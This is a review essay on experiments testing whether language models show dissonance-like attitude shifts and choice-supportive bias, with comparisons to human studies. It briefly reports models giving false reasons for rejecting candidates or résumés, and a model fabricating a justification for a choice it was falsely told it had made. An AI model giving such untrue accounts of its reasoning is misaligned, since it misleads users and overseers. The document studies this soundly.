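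The second study had 900 conversations, 150 in each of six groups. Three groups got the same offer of a choice. In the other three, the researchers told the model that it "must" write a particular essay and that they insisted on it. They had predicted that having a choice would make no difference, because a machine presumably has no sense of itself as an agent.

| Essay | Average score, ordered to write it | Average score, offered a choice | Difference |
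|---|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.846 | 1.241 | 0.395 |
| Normal distribution | −0.100 | 0.005 | 0.105 |
| Against Putin | −0.913 | −1.081 | −0.168 |

Relative to the controls, the offer of a choice increased the shift by similar amounts, 0.29 after essays for Putin and 0.27 after essays against him. Both increases were statistically significant. Without the comparison to controls, choice seems to matter much more for the favourable essays, because offering it raised the score a little even in the control group.

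The gap between the two kinds of essay was 1.76 when the model was told which essay to write and 2.32 when it had a choice. The first gap is about three quarters of the second. Lehr and colleagues note that people who have no choice do not typically change their attitudes this much. They accept that part of the shift may be what they call a context window effect, in which favourable text makes further favourable text more likely. Their argument that the model has something like a self depends on the increase in the gap when it had a choice.

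The model might have written better essays when it had a choice. To check this, the researchers had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 rate all 600 essays on quality and on how favourable they were to Putin. Adjusting for these ratings did not noticeably reduce the effect of choice. Pasting the same essays after both kinds of prompt would have been a stricter check, and is easy to do with a language model.

The selection artifact is not a serious problem here, because the researchers chose which side the model's essays would argue. However, they did discard and rerun the rare conversations in which the model refused.

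### How large the shift was

Lehr told the Harvard Gazette that the effects were statistically enormous (*Can AI be as irrational as we are?*, 2025). In the conversations that offered a choice, average scores after the essays for and against Putin differed by 4.18 within-group standard deviations. This measure, Cohen's d, rarely exceeds 1 in experiments with people.

Comparing the model with people in standard deviations is misleading. In a human experiment, the standard deviation reflects how much people differ from each other. Repeated runs of one model vary much less, so even a moderate shift produces a very large d. According to the Gazette, the model rated Putin's leadership 1.5 points higher after choosing to write for him than after choosing to write against him, and his impact on Russia 2 points higher. Those differences are substantial on a 7-point scale, but differences that large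 could also occur in people.

The symmetry of the results is also hard to explain by dissonance. Unless the model's initial view of Putin was exactly neutral, one of the two essays leaned the same way as that view and should have caused less dissonance. Yet choice increased the shift by almost the same amount in both directions.

### The objection of Cummins and colleagues

Lehr and colleagues reasoned that a context window effect should depend on the essay's content and not on whether the model had a choice about writing it. Because choice did matter, they concluded that something more humanlike was involved.

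Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) rejected the first step of this argument in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, a letter to the journal that had published the study. Everything a model produces depends on its context, which includes the sentence offering a choice as well as the essay. An effect of choice is therefore also a context effect, and the question is why this particular one occurs. They cite research in which small, arbitrary changes to a prompt's format or wording dramatically changed models' answers. A model doesn't need a self to be affected by formatting, and they see no evidence that the effect of choice is any different.

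Other irrelevant features have similar effects. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (2026), GPT-4o gave higher guilt ratings when it read the incriminating evidence last than when it read the same evidence first. The later GPT-5.2 showed a much smaller effect. People also showed an order effect, so resembling people in this way does not require a self either.

The wording of the prompts strengthens the objection, because the two conditions differ in more than the offer of a choice. The researchers offered the choice politely, explaining why they needed one kind of essay and mentioning that they already had some of the other kind. When they gave an order instead, they repeatedly named the required side and insisted on it. The model might, for example, give more guarded ratings to someone who insists on praise for Putin, even if it has no notion of being free to refuse.

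The researchers tested only one way of offering a choice and one way of giving an order. With 900 conversations, they could estimate the effect of these prompts precisely, but not determine whether other wordings would give the same result. The Gazette reports that they confirmed the result with essays on Xi Jinping and Abdel Fattah El-Sisi. This makes it unlikely that the effect is peculiar to Putin, but it does not test other wordings of the offer and the order.

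The results give some reason to doubt that this was an arbitrary effect of wording. The offer of a choice increased the shift after both kinds of essay, as dissonance theory predicts for people, whereas an arbitrary effect could have made the shifts smaller or moved all the ratings in the same direction. With only one pair of wordings, this could still be luck.

Another possible explanation is that the model inferred the assistant's attitude from the assistant's behavior. Readers learn more about a writer's opinions when they are told that the writer freely chose to praise Putin than when they are told that the writer was following orders. Bem thought that people judge their own attitudes in much the same way. A model trained to continue text may have learned this pattern and applied it to the assistant whose answers it is producing. It would then respond to choice much as people do, and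 for a sensible reason rather than by luck, but without needing a self or any drive to be consistent.

### Who wrote the essay

Cummins and colleagues also ran three experiments that repeated the first study, except that in half of the conditions the user supplied the essay instead of asking GPT-4o to write it. They used the ChatGPT website, then the developer interface, and finally a single message containing the whole conversation, with labels showing who had written each part. In all three, the ratings moved towards the essay whether the model or the user had written it.

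If reading someone else's essay shifts the ratings, the shift can occur without the model doing anything that conflicts with its own views, which is good evidence against a dissonance explanation of the basic effect. But Lehr and colleagues had already accepted that much of this effect might come from the context, and the new experiments did not test the disputed quarter because they did not compare giving the model a choice with giving it an order. Chat software also marks which text comes from the user and which from the model, so a model could still treat its own text differently. Experiments that hide or alter the model's earlier choice can test this more directly.

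Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Cummins et al*, rejected the charge that they had treated the model as a person. They had written that GPT-4o mimics human dissonance and that their results do not indicate sentience. They also presented new data which, they argued, invalidate the evidence in the letter. However, the objection about wording would still apply even if all three of the letter's experiments were wrong.

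The two sides agree on more than the titles of their articles suggest. Both accept that an essay in the context shifts later ratings, and neither disputes that GPT-4o's ratings shifted further when it was offered a choice. If "dissonance" means only that the model behaves as people are expected to behave in this experiment, Lehr and colleagues have a reasonable case, at least for their own prompts. But they also claim that the model has acquired the kernels of a humanlike drive towards consistency and some analogue of a self, and the data do not favour that claim over the simpler explanations.

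### The same kind of experiment with people

Lehr and colleagues compared GPT-4o with a human pattern they described as well replicated. A year earlier, *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) had tested the effect of choice with 4,898 students in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. The study adapted a 1983 experiment by Croyle and Cooper that had only ten people per group and an implausibly large effect of 2.40 standard deviations.

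In most of the laboratories, students learned that their university was considering a substantial increase in tuition fees. One group agreed to write arguments for the increase after an experimenter reminded them that this was voluntary. The experimenter simply told a second group to begin writing such arguments. A third group had the same freedom as the first but suggested other topics for the university to look into. Everyone had up to five minutes to write, then rated the fee increase from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree). Finally, they reported how free they had felt to decline and how they had felt while writing.

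| Average answer | Argued for higher fees, free to decline | Argued for higher fees, told to write | Wrote on other topics, free to decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to decline (1–9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Agreed with higher fees (1–9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Felt uncomfortable (1–5) | 2.13 | 2.16 | 1.87 |
| Felt conflicted (1–5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

The reminder made students feel freer to decline, but it made no difference to their opinion of the fees. The estimated effect of choice was −0.03 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.04. Most students had also given their opinion at least a week before the experiment, and choice had no significant effect on how much it changed.

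Students who argued for higher fees did end up less opposed to them than students who wrote about other topics, by 0.26 standard deviations. They also felt more uncomfortable and conflicted, which fits Festinger's original idea that inconsistency is what matters. But among students who were free to decline, those who felt worse ended up less favourable to the increase. If discomfort had driven the change, one would expect the opposite, although changing one's mind may also reduce discomfort. The students may simply have persuaded themselves by thinking of good arguments.

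GPT-4o's shift was about two to three times the human shift when each is measured as a share of its scale's range, but about ten times as large in standard deviations. The students moved by 0.46 points, or about 6% of the range of their scale. Based on the figures for the conversations with a choice, GPT-4o's ratings rose by roughly 0.8 to 1 point relative to the control group after a favourable essay, or 13% to 18% of the range of its scale.

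### Did the students in the control group feel free?

Several psychologists have questioned whether the replication was a fair test. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) responds to their criticisms. Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones pointed out that even the students who were told to write rated their freedom near the middle of the scale. Those students may have felt free enough to experience dissonance, in which case both groups would have changed their opinions for the same reason.

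Sleegers and colleagues looked at 61 earlier studies that reported how free people had felt. The groups with little choice had usually felt less free than the students in the replication, as the critics said. But in nine of the studies, those groups had felt freer than the students, and researchers had still interpreted the results as support for dissonance theory. Psychologists also disagree about how little freedom a person must feel for the effect to disappear. The critics may still be right, but testing their claim would require a new experiment with a stronger contrast between choosing and being ordered.

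In *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024) reanalysed the data, comparing students by how free they said they had felt instead of by their group. Among students who argued for higher fees, only those who reported a high degree of freedom had shifted their attitudes towards the position in their essay.

This looks like the missing effect, but it has a weakness similar to the free-choice paradigm's, because the students' own answers sort them into groups. Sleegers and colleagues suggest that students who strongly oppose higher fees may both feel less free when writing in favour of them and be harder to persuade. The students also reported their freedom after giving their opinion of the fees, so those who had come to support the increase may have found it easier to believe that they had written willingly.

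The replication is therefore much better evidence about the effect of choice than the reanalysis is. Its result does not apply to the free-choice experiments that exclude the artifact, but it makes the comparison with GPT-4o rather odd, because the model's sensitivity to choice is closer to the textbook description of people than to how people behaved in the largest experiment.

### Preferences that a model has only read about

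One possible reason is that GPT-4o learned the pattern from descriptions of it. Lehr told the Gazette that, unlike biases about social groups, dissonance is not known to be embedded in language. But introductory psychology courses routinely teach the classic experiments, and a large model's training data probably contain many accounts of them. The researchers also offered the choice in wording typical of those experiments. No experiment in the exchange tests this explanation, but there is evidence that models readily adopt preferences and biases from text in their input.

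Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, told GPT-4o and the open-weight model Qwen2.5-72B about two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas. One Tenit was worth one Tana. In one version, the models read that people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, 26 Tenits to 28 Tanas, and so on. In the other, the preferences were reversed. The researchers then asked each model whether it preferred a sure payment in one currency or a lottery with an equal chance of paying 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas. They ran each version 100 times with each model.

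Both models tended to favour the currency that people preferred. When the sure payment was 10, equal to the lottery's expected amount, 37.5% of the runs took it in the popular currency but not in the other. When the sure payment was 5, half the expected amount, the figure fell to 17.0%.

This might be reasonable, since people could have a good reason, not mentioned in the prompt, for liking one currency. So in a second study the researchers changed the numbers to make the reported choices uninformative. In one example, people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, as anyone would if the currencies were worth the same. The models still favoured the currency people had picked, by about as much as before (0.72 standard deviations). In its explanations, GPT-4o always inferred a general preference for that currency.

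The inference is less foolish than it seems, because the researchers had also told the models that people tend to treat the two currencies differently. Someone who reads this and then sees only examples of people taking Tenits might reasonably guess that people like Tenits. The study also had no human participants, so it cannot show whether people would have done any better.

Yechiam and Tarabeih then tested whether research papers have a similar influence. They gave the models abstracts about loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains, and asked whether they would accept various bets. With no abstract, GPT-4o gave losses about 1.09 times the weight of gains. This ratio rose to 1.79 after an abstract reporting an average of 1.96 in people, and was 1.04 after one reporting 1.07. Qwen's ratios differed less, at 1.17 after the first abstract and 1.05 after the second.

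If a model can pick up a bias from a description of human behaviour, it might pick up the effect of choice in a dissonance experiment the same way. But the researchers had told the models to answer using only the information in the abstract, so the models were partly just following instructions. The abstracts were also in the models' context, and a description that appeared once in the training data may have much less influence.

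The currency experiments are stronger evidence about the basic shift in the Putin study. The models in the currency experiments had not written an essay or made an earlier choice, so they had no action of their own to justify. A preference described in the context was enough to change their answers, which supports Cummins and colleagues' explanation of the Putin ratings.

Yechiam and Tarabeih's results are less informative about the extra shift after an offer of a choice, because they never compared people who chose freely with people who had orders. Their second study suggests that models can respond to the language of preference without working out what a choice implies. "Freely choose" is part of that language, unlike "I insist", so the wording alone might explain the larger shift after a free choice. Researchers could test this by giving GPT-4o an essay by another writer and varying only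 whether that writer had chosen the topic or been ordered to take it. If the ratings still shifted more when the writer had chosen freely, the extra shift would not depend on the model having made a choice itself.

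## How language models describe chosen and rejected options

In *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, Zhuang, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested models for choice-supportive bias, the tendency to remember or judge an option more favourably because one chose it. They had models choose between options, then compared how the models described the chosen and rejected ones. This was closer to Brehm's procedure than the Putin experiments, in which GPT-4o never had to give up one option for another.

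### The memory experiment with people

Their first task copies an experiment from Henkel and Mather's *Memory attributions for choices* (2007). Eighty undergraduates made five choices, for example between two roommates or two used cars. Each car had five good and five bad features. The red car, for example, had comfortable seats and an unidentified rattle, and the black one had a sun roof and some rust. Two days later, the students had to say whether each feature on a list belonged to the first option, the second or neither. They assigned more of the good features to the option they had chosen.

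In a second experiment, the researchers waited a week and then reminded students of their choices, but half of the reminders that counted toward the results were false. The 48 students who seemed to believe the reminders showed just as much memory bias towards the supposedly chosen option after a false reminder (0.50 on a standardised scale) as after a true one (0.47). The bias therefore depended on what students believed they had chosen. Someone who cannot remember which car had the sun roof may guess that it was the one she picked, since she presumably picked the better car. This guess requires no discomfort or change in liking.

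Benney and Henkel (2006) found the same bias in people who thought an option had been picked for them in their best interest, but not in people who thought the selection was random. This also suggests that people infer an option's features from the reason for the choice. *Choice-Supportive Misremembering* (Lind, Visentini and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes misremembered facts from changes in how attractive an option seems, so even a clear memory bias would not count as spreading of alternatives.

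### The memory task with models

Zhuang and colleagues gave 17 models from the GPT, Claude, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families five pairs of options, with ten features per option. Each model picked one option from every pair. Later in the same conversation, it received a list of old and new features and had to assign each to an option or identify it as new. The researchers shuffled the options and features in every round and set the temperature to 0.

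A model without the bias should be about equally accurate for chosen and rejected options. Most models were more accurate about the good features of the options they had chosen, because they tended to assign good features to those options.

The results for bad features differed by model family. GPT models tended to assign these to the chosen option too, which looks more like a general tendency to answer "chosen" than a bias in that option's favour. Models from the other families showed a bias similar to people's or, as with Llama 3.1 8B, a stronger one. Larger models were generally less biased than smaller ones from the same family and generation, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no significant bias. Most models recognised new features as new, and those that didn't were usually small.

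Unlike the students, the models did not have to remember the features, because the full lists were still in their context. Their mistakes were misreadings, and newer models that read long texts more accurately should make fewer of them. Zhuang and colleagues therefore designed a second task that does not depend on recall.

### Interpreting neutral features

The second task uses two agents, each a separately prompted language model. The first agent reads about two candidates, each with three good, three bad and three neutral features, and picks one. The second agent receives the descriptions and the decision, and interprets the neutral features. To give an invented example, a candidate might have spent ten years at one company, which could suggest loyalty or a lack of ambition. GPT-4o then scores each interpretation from −5 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable).

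The researchers ran this task 50 times with each of 19 models, assigning the features to the candidates at random each time. All 19 models interpreted the rejected candidate's neutral features unfavourably on average, and most interpreted the chosen candidate's features favourably or neutrally. Llama 3.1 70B showed the least bias. The pattern also appeared when GPT-4o interpreted features in four other areas (life choices, personal preferences, public policy and healthcare).

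Zhuang and colleagues then changed the prompt so that the candidate "was chosen by you" instead of just "was chosen". They also gave the task to 284 people with university backgrounds, who made their own choices before interpreting the features. GPT-4o scored their answers the same way.

| Who interpreted the features | Chosen candidate | Rejected candidate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, "was chosen" | 2.30 | −1.6 | 3.9 |
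| Model, "was chosen by you" | 3.50 | −2.3 | 5.8 |
| People, after their own choice | 2.11 | −2.17 | 4.28 |

Adding "by you" increased the gap by 1.9 points. The paper reports the variation in the models' scores as standard errors, but its test results are consistent with these figures only if they are standard deviations. If so, with 50 runs of each version, the increase is about five times its standard error and very unlikely to be due to chance.

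Zhuang and colleagues conclude that the bias grows when a model perceives itself as in control. But the second agent had not made the decision in either version, so two words in the prompt caused the larger gap. A model told that it made a decision may simply take on the role of defending it. Still, the result fits Kumaran and colleagues' finding that a model's tendency to stick with an earlier answer disappears when the prompt attributes that answer to another model.

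Zhuang and colleagues also conclude that many of the models are less biased than well-educated people. The scores for the original wording support this, but the human participants had made the choice themselves, so "was chosen by you" is the closer comparison. With that wording, the model's gap was larger than the human one. The human study also used only one scenario.

### The gap after a choice is not spread

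Spread is a change in the gap between two options, and these scores measure only the gap after the decision. In the following invented cases, someone has also scored the same neutral features before the decision. Each pair gives the chosen candidate's score first and the rejected candidate's second.

| What happens | Before | After | Gap after the decision | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The decision changes the interpretation | 0, 0 | 2, −2 | 4 | 4 |
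| The interpretation was there all along | 2, −2 | 2, −2 | 4 | 0 |
| The decision makes the interpretation more balanced | 3, −3 | 2, −2 | 4 | −2 |
| The chosen candidate catches up | −1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 2 |

Zhuang and colleagues' method gives the same result in the first three cases, although only the first is an example of choice-supportive bias. It would miss a real spread of 2 in the last case.

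Random assignment makes the first case more plausible, because neither candidate has better neutral features on average before the decision. However, the first agent reads the neutral features before it decides. If it treats ten years at one company as a small advantage, it is more likely to pick the candidate with that feature. A second agent running on the same model will probably also describe the feature favourably, even if it ignores the decision. This is another form of the selection artifact. The second agent also reads the good and bad features, and more impressive strengths may lead it to describe a candidate's neutral features more favourably.

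Neither problem explains the effect of "by you". Those words appear only after the decision, so they cannot influence which candidate the first agent picks. This comparison is the study's best evidence that information about a choice can change how a model describes the options. But both conditions involve a choice and differ only in how it is described, so the comparison does not show how much of the original gap of 3.9 came from the decision.

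Using two agents creates a further difficulty. In Brehm's experiment, the student who chose the toaster also rated it again. Here, the second agent is more like a stranger who is told that she took the toaster and is asked to comment on its colour. The stranger might reasonably assume that the colour was one of her reasons and describe it as attractive. He has no choice of his own to justify, and his comment is weak evidence of whether she now likes the toaster more. One passage in the paper describes a single agent that both chooses and comments, but the detailed description of the method has two agents.

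Using GPT-4o as the scorer may also have affected the results. It judged how far an answer implicitly supported the chosen option, so it presumably had access to the choice. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), five smaller models acting as judges substantially rewrote their explanations after seeing a label, even when their verdict stayed the same. In two of the five, the new explanations also leaned noticeably towards the label. A scorer with access to the choice might similarly rate a neutral sentence about the chosen option as praise. Three of the researchers checked more than 100 scores and considered them valid, which makes large errors unlikely. Hiding the choice from the scorer would have been a stricter check.

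### Reasons that do not match the options

Other experiments show that models' descriptions of the options can misrepresent how they evaluate them. In Rastogi's *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026), models chose among several short profiles of people or films and then said what a rejected profile lacked. About 32% of the specific complaints were false because the profile contained the fact that the model said was missing. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) reports that models choosing between equally qualified applicants sometimes gave untrue reasons, such as better formatting when the résumés looked alike.

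A model may make a false complaint about the rejected option because it now rates that option lower, or only because the prompt asked for a fault. To test whether the stated reasons affect the choice, Rastogi added the missing fact to the rejected profile and asked the model to choose again. With three small open-weight models and four profiles to choose from, this changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length (odds ratio 3.57). The difference was not significant with three other models, or with six profiles instead of four.

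Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, gives an extreme example of a model describing two options to match the choice it was told it had made. DeepSeek-V3 compared two chatbot responses, preferred B, and called A unhelpful and repetitive. When Wu then told the model that it had preferred A and asked why, it described A as focused and clear, and B as confusing. Its initial preference had been weak, and this was the only one of 100 pilot trials in which it accepted the false statement. But the example shows that a favourable description after a choice need not reflect the evaluation that led to the choice.

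### Training models to ignore the choice

In *Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation* (December 2025), Zhuang, Wang and colleagues tried to remove the bias by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a small set of examples. They used two kinds.

- **Paired evaluations (2,000 examples).** The model evaluates the same feature once as part of a chosen option and once as part of a rejected one. The prompt tells it not to let the outcome influence its answer, and the answer classifies the feature itself as good, bad or neutral.
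- **Questions about facts (500 examples).** The model picks an option based on the stated features, and then says which option had which feature. The list also includes features that none of the options had.

The models generated most of the answers themselves at temperature 0 and were then trained on them. Much of the training therefore teaches a model to give, without instructions, answers it could already give when instructed.

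The researchers tested four models on both tasks before and after training, with 50 trials per model. They took new material from film data and product reviews, and used five options per trial in the evaluation task. GPT-4o again did the scoring. The table gives evaluation scores for the chosen options first, then the rejected ones. The memory gap is the difference in accuracy between the good features of chosen options and those of rejected options.

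| Model | Evaluation scores before | Evaluation scores after | Memory gap before | Memory gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.76, −2.54 | 0.13, −0.10 | 0.321 | −0.068 |
| GPT-4o | 2.30, −3.00 | 0.08, −0.12 | 0.120 | 0.010 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.23, −0.23 | 0.02, −0.02 | 0.070 | 0.028 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.07, −3.30 | 0.11, −0.17 | 0.057 | 0.006 |

The paper's abstract reports average improvements across all four models of 81.5% in the memory task and 94.3% in the evaluation task. The figures in its introduction, 83.7% and 94.7%, are for GPT-4o-mini alone.

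The improvement in memory is doubtful. Before training, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 assigned 79% to 87% of the old features correctly. After training, both assigned about half correctly, which is no better than guessing between "chosen" and "not chosen". A model that guesses at random has no bias, but it is also no longer using the text. Zhuang, Wang and colleagues write that the training preserved factual accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with these results unless they calculated the before and after figures differently.

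The evaluation result is stronger, but it has a similar weakness. The training rewards calling neutral features neutral, and the test contains only neutral features. A model that had learned to call everything neutral would score close to zero for both options, whether or not it had learned to ignore the choice. A better test would also check that the trained models still describe good features as good and bad ones as bad. The models kept their general abilities, with scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, falling by only about one percentage point.

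Even if fine-tuning removed the bias completely, we would learn little about where it came from. Zhuang, Wang and colleagues suggest that models learn it from text in which people justify their choices with praise. This is plausible, and fine-tuning could weaken such an association, but training can suppress a behaviour whatever its source. If someone taught the student to write balanced product reviews, her reviews would praise the toaster less, whether or not choosing it had made her like it more.

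The partial treatments are more informative about the cause. Training on the paired evaluations alone reduced the evaluation gap by 88.2% on average but made the memory bias 20.5% larger. If a single tendency to favour the chosen option caused both biases, both would probably shrink, although fine-tuning often has narrow effects. Training may therefore have changed how the models answer one kind of question rather than a general preference for what they chose.

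Even without training, asking the models to reason step by step also reduced the evaluation gap, by 88.2% on average. In DeepSeek-R1, the gap fell from 5.37 points to 0.01. Because the gap shrinks so much when the prompt asks for reasoning, it looks more like a default way of answering than a lasting change in how the models evaluate the options.

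## 2025 and 2026: hiding or altering the model's earlier choice

Researchers can test how a model's choice affects its later answers by removing the choice from the model's context. Kumaran and colleagues did this in 2025 with factual questions, so they measured how confident a model was in an answer rather than how much it liked an option.

### Answering the same question twice

In the first turn, a model chose which of two figures was a town's latitude, for example whether Ban Pa Sak lies at 16.8 or 25.3 degrees. The wrong figure was 50% above or below the right one, which made the task hard enough that Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model from Google, answered wrongly about a quarter of the time. The model replied with "a" or "b", and the researchers calculated its confidence in each option from the probabilities of those two tokens.

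In the second turn, the model got the first question again, together with its reply and a new message. In half of the 36 versions, the reply was intact. In the others, it read "My answer is xx", and the message explained that "xx" had replaced the original answer. The message also reported advice from another model, which the researchers had invented. This adviser agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it, or gave no usable advice because its own answer was "xx" too. Its stated accuracy ranged from 50% (chance) to 100%. Gemma 3 12B answered 2,000 questions in each version.

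The model changed its answer, on average across the three kinds of advice, 32.5% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. When the adviser disagreed, the rates were 85.0% and 39.2%. Without usable advice, the model never changed a visible answer, and the averages imply that it changed a hidden one about 12% of the time. That 12% is ordinary inconsistency from random sampling and small differences between the two prompts.

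The researchers also tracked the model's confidence in the option it had picked first, whatever it picked in the end. Leaving the first answer visible raised this confidence by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. Without usable advice, when the model had learned nothing new, confidence still rose by 0.21 if the answer was visible, but by only 0.001 if it was hidden.

Higher confidence and fewer changes of mind are largely one finding, because the final answer is a random draw from the same probabilities that the researchers convert into confidence. Giving a final answer is like the student choosing between the toaster and the lamp a second time, instead of rating them again.

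Three other models showed the same pattern. OpenAI does not reveal the token probabilities of o1-preview, so the researchers could not calculate its confidence.

| Model | Fewer changes of mind with answer visible (percentage points) | Changes after opposing advice, answer hidden | Changes after opposing advice, answer visible | Rise in confidence with answer visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 19.4 | 85.0% | 39.2% | 0.21 |
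| Gemma 3 27B | 16.7 | 73.8% | 39.2% | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o | 15.3 | 87.9% | 83.8% | 0.14 |
| o1-preview | 24.5 | 81.8% | 36.2% | – |

A fifth model, DeepSeek 7B, changed its answer more often when the adviser agreed with it (47.2%) than when the adviser disagreed (33.7%). The researchers concluded that the model could not follow advice and did not analyse it further.

Showing GPT-4o its earlier answer had a large effect only when no advice opposed that answer. Without usable advice, GPT-4o changed 35.2% of its answers when they were hidden and 0.7% when they were visible. After opposing advice, it usually gave up its answer whether the answer was hidden or visible.

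The models also gave opposing advice too much weight. Suppose a model is 75% confident in b, and an adviser with 70% accuracy says a. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence in b should fall to about 56%, so it should keep its answer. When its answer was hidden, Gemma 3 12B's confidence fell on average 2.58 times as far as it should have, which in this example would take it to about 27%. The model also overreacted to objections when its answer was visible. Someone who wanted to justify a choice would probably play down evidence against it, so these results do not look like self-justification.

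### Why hiding the answer controls for the artifact

The selection artifact could arise here too. Suppose the first answer reveals a slight leaning towards b that the first confidence score understates, and that this leaning alone would raise the second score by 0.05, whether or not the answer was still in the transcript. If seeing the answer adds another 0.21, the researchers would find a rise of 0.26 with the answer visible and 0.05 with it hidden. Subtracting 0.05 from 0.26 leaves the 0.21 that comes from seeing the answer.

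The hidden condition therefore serves as a control, like the rate-rate-choose order. But the model makes a choice in both conditions, which differ only in what the model can read afterwards.

The artifact should be small in this experiment. The software drew the first answer at random from the probabilities that the researchers recorded, so the answer adds almost no information beyond those probabilities.

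A weakness of the comparison is that hiding the answer behind "xx" may itself change the model's confidence. Without usable advice, GPT-4o's confidence in its first choice rose by 0.14 when the answer was visible and fell by 0.15 when it was hidden. Gemma 3 27B's rose by 0.14 and fell by 0.08. The falls could be regression to the mean, which would also affect the visible condition, so it would be right to subtract the hidden condition's change from the visible condition's. But a message saying that somebody has replaced the model's answer might also lower its confidence in that answer. In that case, about half of the difference in GPT-4o would come from the way the researchers hid the answer.

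### Confidence as a substitute for liking

With two options, the confidence scores always add up to 1, so if the chosen option gains 0.21, the rejected one loses 0.21 and the spread is 0.42, whatever happened inside the model. The following invented example uses the softmax formula at temperature 1.

| What happens | Logit of chosen option | Logit of rejected option | Confidence in chosen option | Confidence in rejected option |
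|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the choice | 1 | 0 | 73% | 27% |
| Only the chosen option gains | 2 | 0 | 88% | 12% |
| Only the rejected option loses | 1 | −1 | 88% | 12% |

The last two rows give the same confidence because the softmax depends only on the difference between the logits. The raw logits would not help, since adding the same number to all of them does not change the model's behaviour. So this experiment cannot show whether choosing raises the model's valuation of the chosen option or lowers its valuation of the rejected one. Brehm could measure the two changes separately because each student rated each product on its own scale.

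Confidence, like liking, helps determine which option a model picks, and an earlier choice could affect either. But the student can like both the toaster and the lamp, while only one latitude can be right, so evidence for one figure is evidence against the other. A model that rejects a wrong latitude also gives up nothing of value. Festinger's theory therefore gives little reason to expect dissonance, even though the model may have been unsure.

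Kumaran and colleagues discuss a closer human parallel, an experiment by Jazayeri and Movshon. People first made a two-way judgement about the direction of a field of moving dots, then estimated the exact direction. Their estimates were heavily biased towards their first judgement. This bias can occur without any preference for one direction over another. One explanation is that people treat their own decision as a summary of the evidence and stop considering the alternatives.

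The way researchers measure confidence also matters. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had eight models answer questions and state how confident they were. Each model later saw its answer again and decided whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted that decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The average difference was 0.16 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction. Confidence calculated from token probabilities predicted both about equally well, although it worked less well for models that reason before answering.

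A model's stated confidence thus partly reflects its tendency to stick with an answer. This tendency is closer than an estimate of correctness to the attitude dissonance researchers want to measure, but it differs from liking, because a model could stick with its choice of the toaster without rating the toaster any higher.

### Whose answer it was

A model might keep a visible answer simply by copying it. Kumaran and colleagues tested this with an easy task, picking the even number from a pair, and replaced the model's correct answer with the wrong one. The model changed 74.5% of these wrong answers and 8.8% of visible correct ones, so it was not copying blindly. But the right answer was obvious in this task, and a model may still rely on the visible letter when it is unsure about a latitude.

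Another possibility is that text in the context outweighs knowledge from training. To test this, the researchers put the latitudes of 400 made-up towns in the prompt, so everything the model needed was in its context. The model still changed its answer less often when its earlier answer was visible (17.2%) than when it was hidden (33.2%).

In the last of these tests, the researchers told the model that the first answer came from another model of similar size. The model changed the answer 31.3% of the time when the answer was hidden and 33.2% when it was visible, so seeing the answer no longer made the model more likely to keep it. Kumaran and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the model sticks to an answer only if the answer is its own.

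The result is odd if the model was simply using the first answer as evidence. An ideal reasoner would pay more attention to another model's answer, which could contain new information, than to its own earlier answer, which only repeats what it could work out again. However, the new prompt also included a warning that the other model's accuracy was unknown, and the original prompt had no such warning about the model's own answer. The warning alone might have led the model to ignore the other model's answer.

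Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, found no sign that ownership mattered. Ni tested Qwen3.5-27B on multiple-choice questions that it answered correctly only some of the time. After the model answered correctly, Ni told it that another participant favoured a particular wrong option. The model switched to a wrong answer in 27.6% of cases, compared with 1.9% when its own reasoning and answer were in the conversation as its previous turn.

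Part of that difference comes from answers that change without any advice. After correcting for this, Ni found that the earlier text reduced the effect of the advice by 22.3 percentage points when the text appeared as the model's own and by 22.2 points when it appeared as another participant's. When the wrong advice came with a persuasive argument, the reductions were 16.3 and 15.8 points. Ni could not rule out an ownership effect of about five points.

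These results don't necessarily contradict the latitude experiment. Ni's model could reread a whole argument, which is equally convincing whoever wrote it, but Gemma 3 12B had only the letter of an answer. A bare letter is more persuasive if there is reason to trust its source. Ni did test a bare answer from another participant, but about a fifth of the replies in that condition hit the length limit, too many to draw a conclusion.

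Ni's experiment also shows that the model corrected fewer mistakes when its earlier text was present. When its first answer was wrong and a participant named the right option, the model corrected itself in 23.3% of cases with its earlier text present and 80.2% with it absent. Ni also cites *Silent Dissent* (2026), in which hiding an agent's earlier answer nearly doubled how often it gave in to a mistaken majority.

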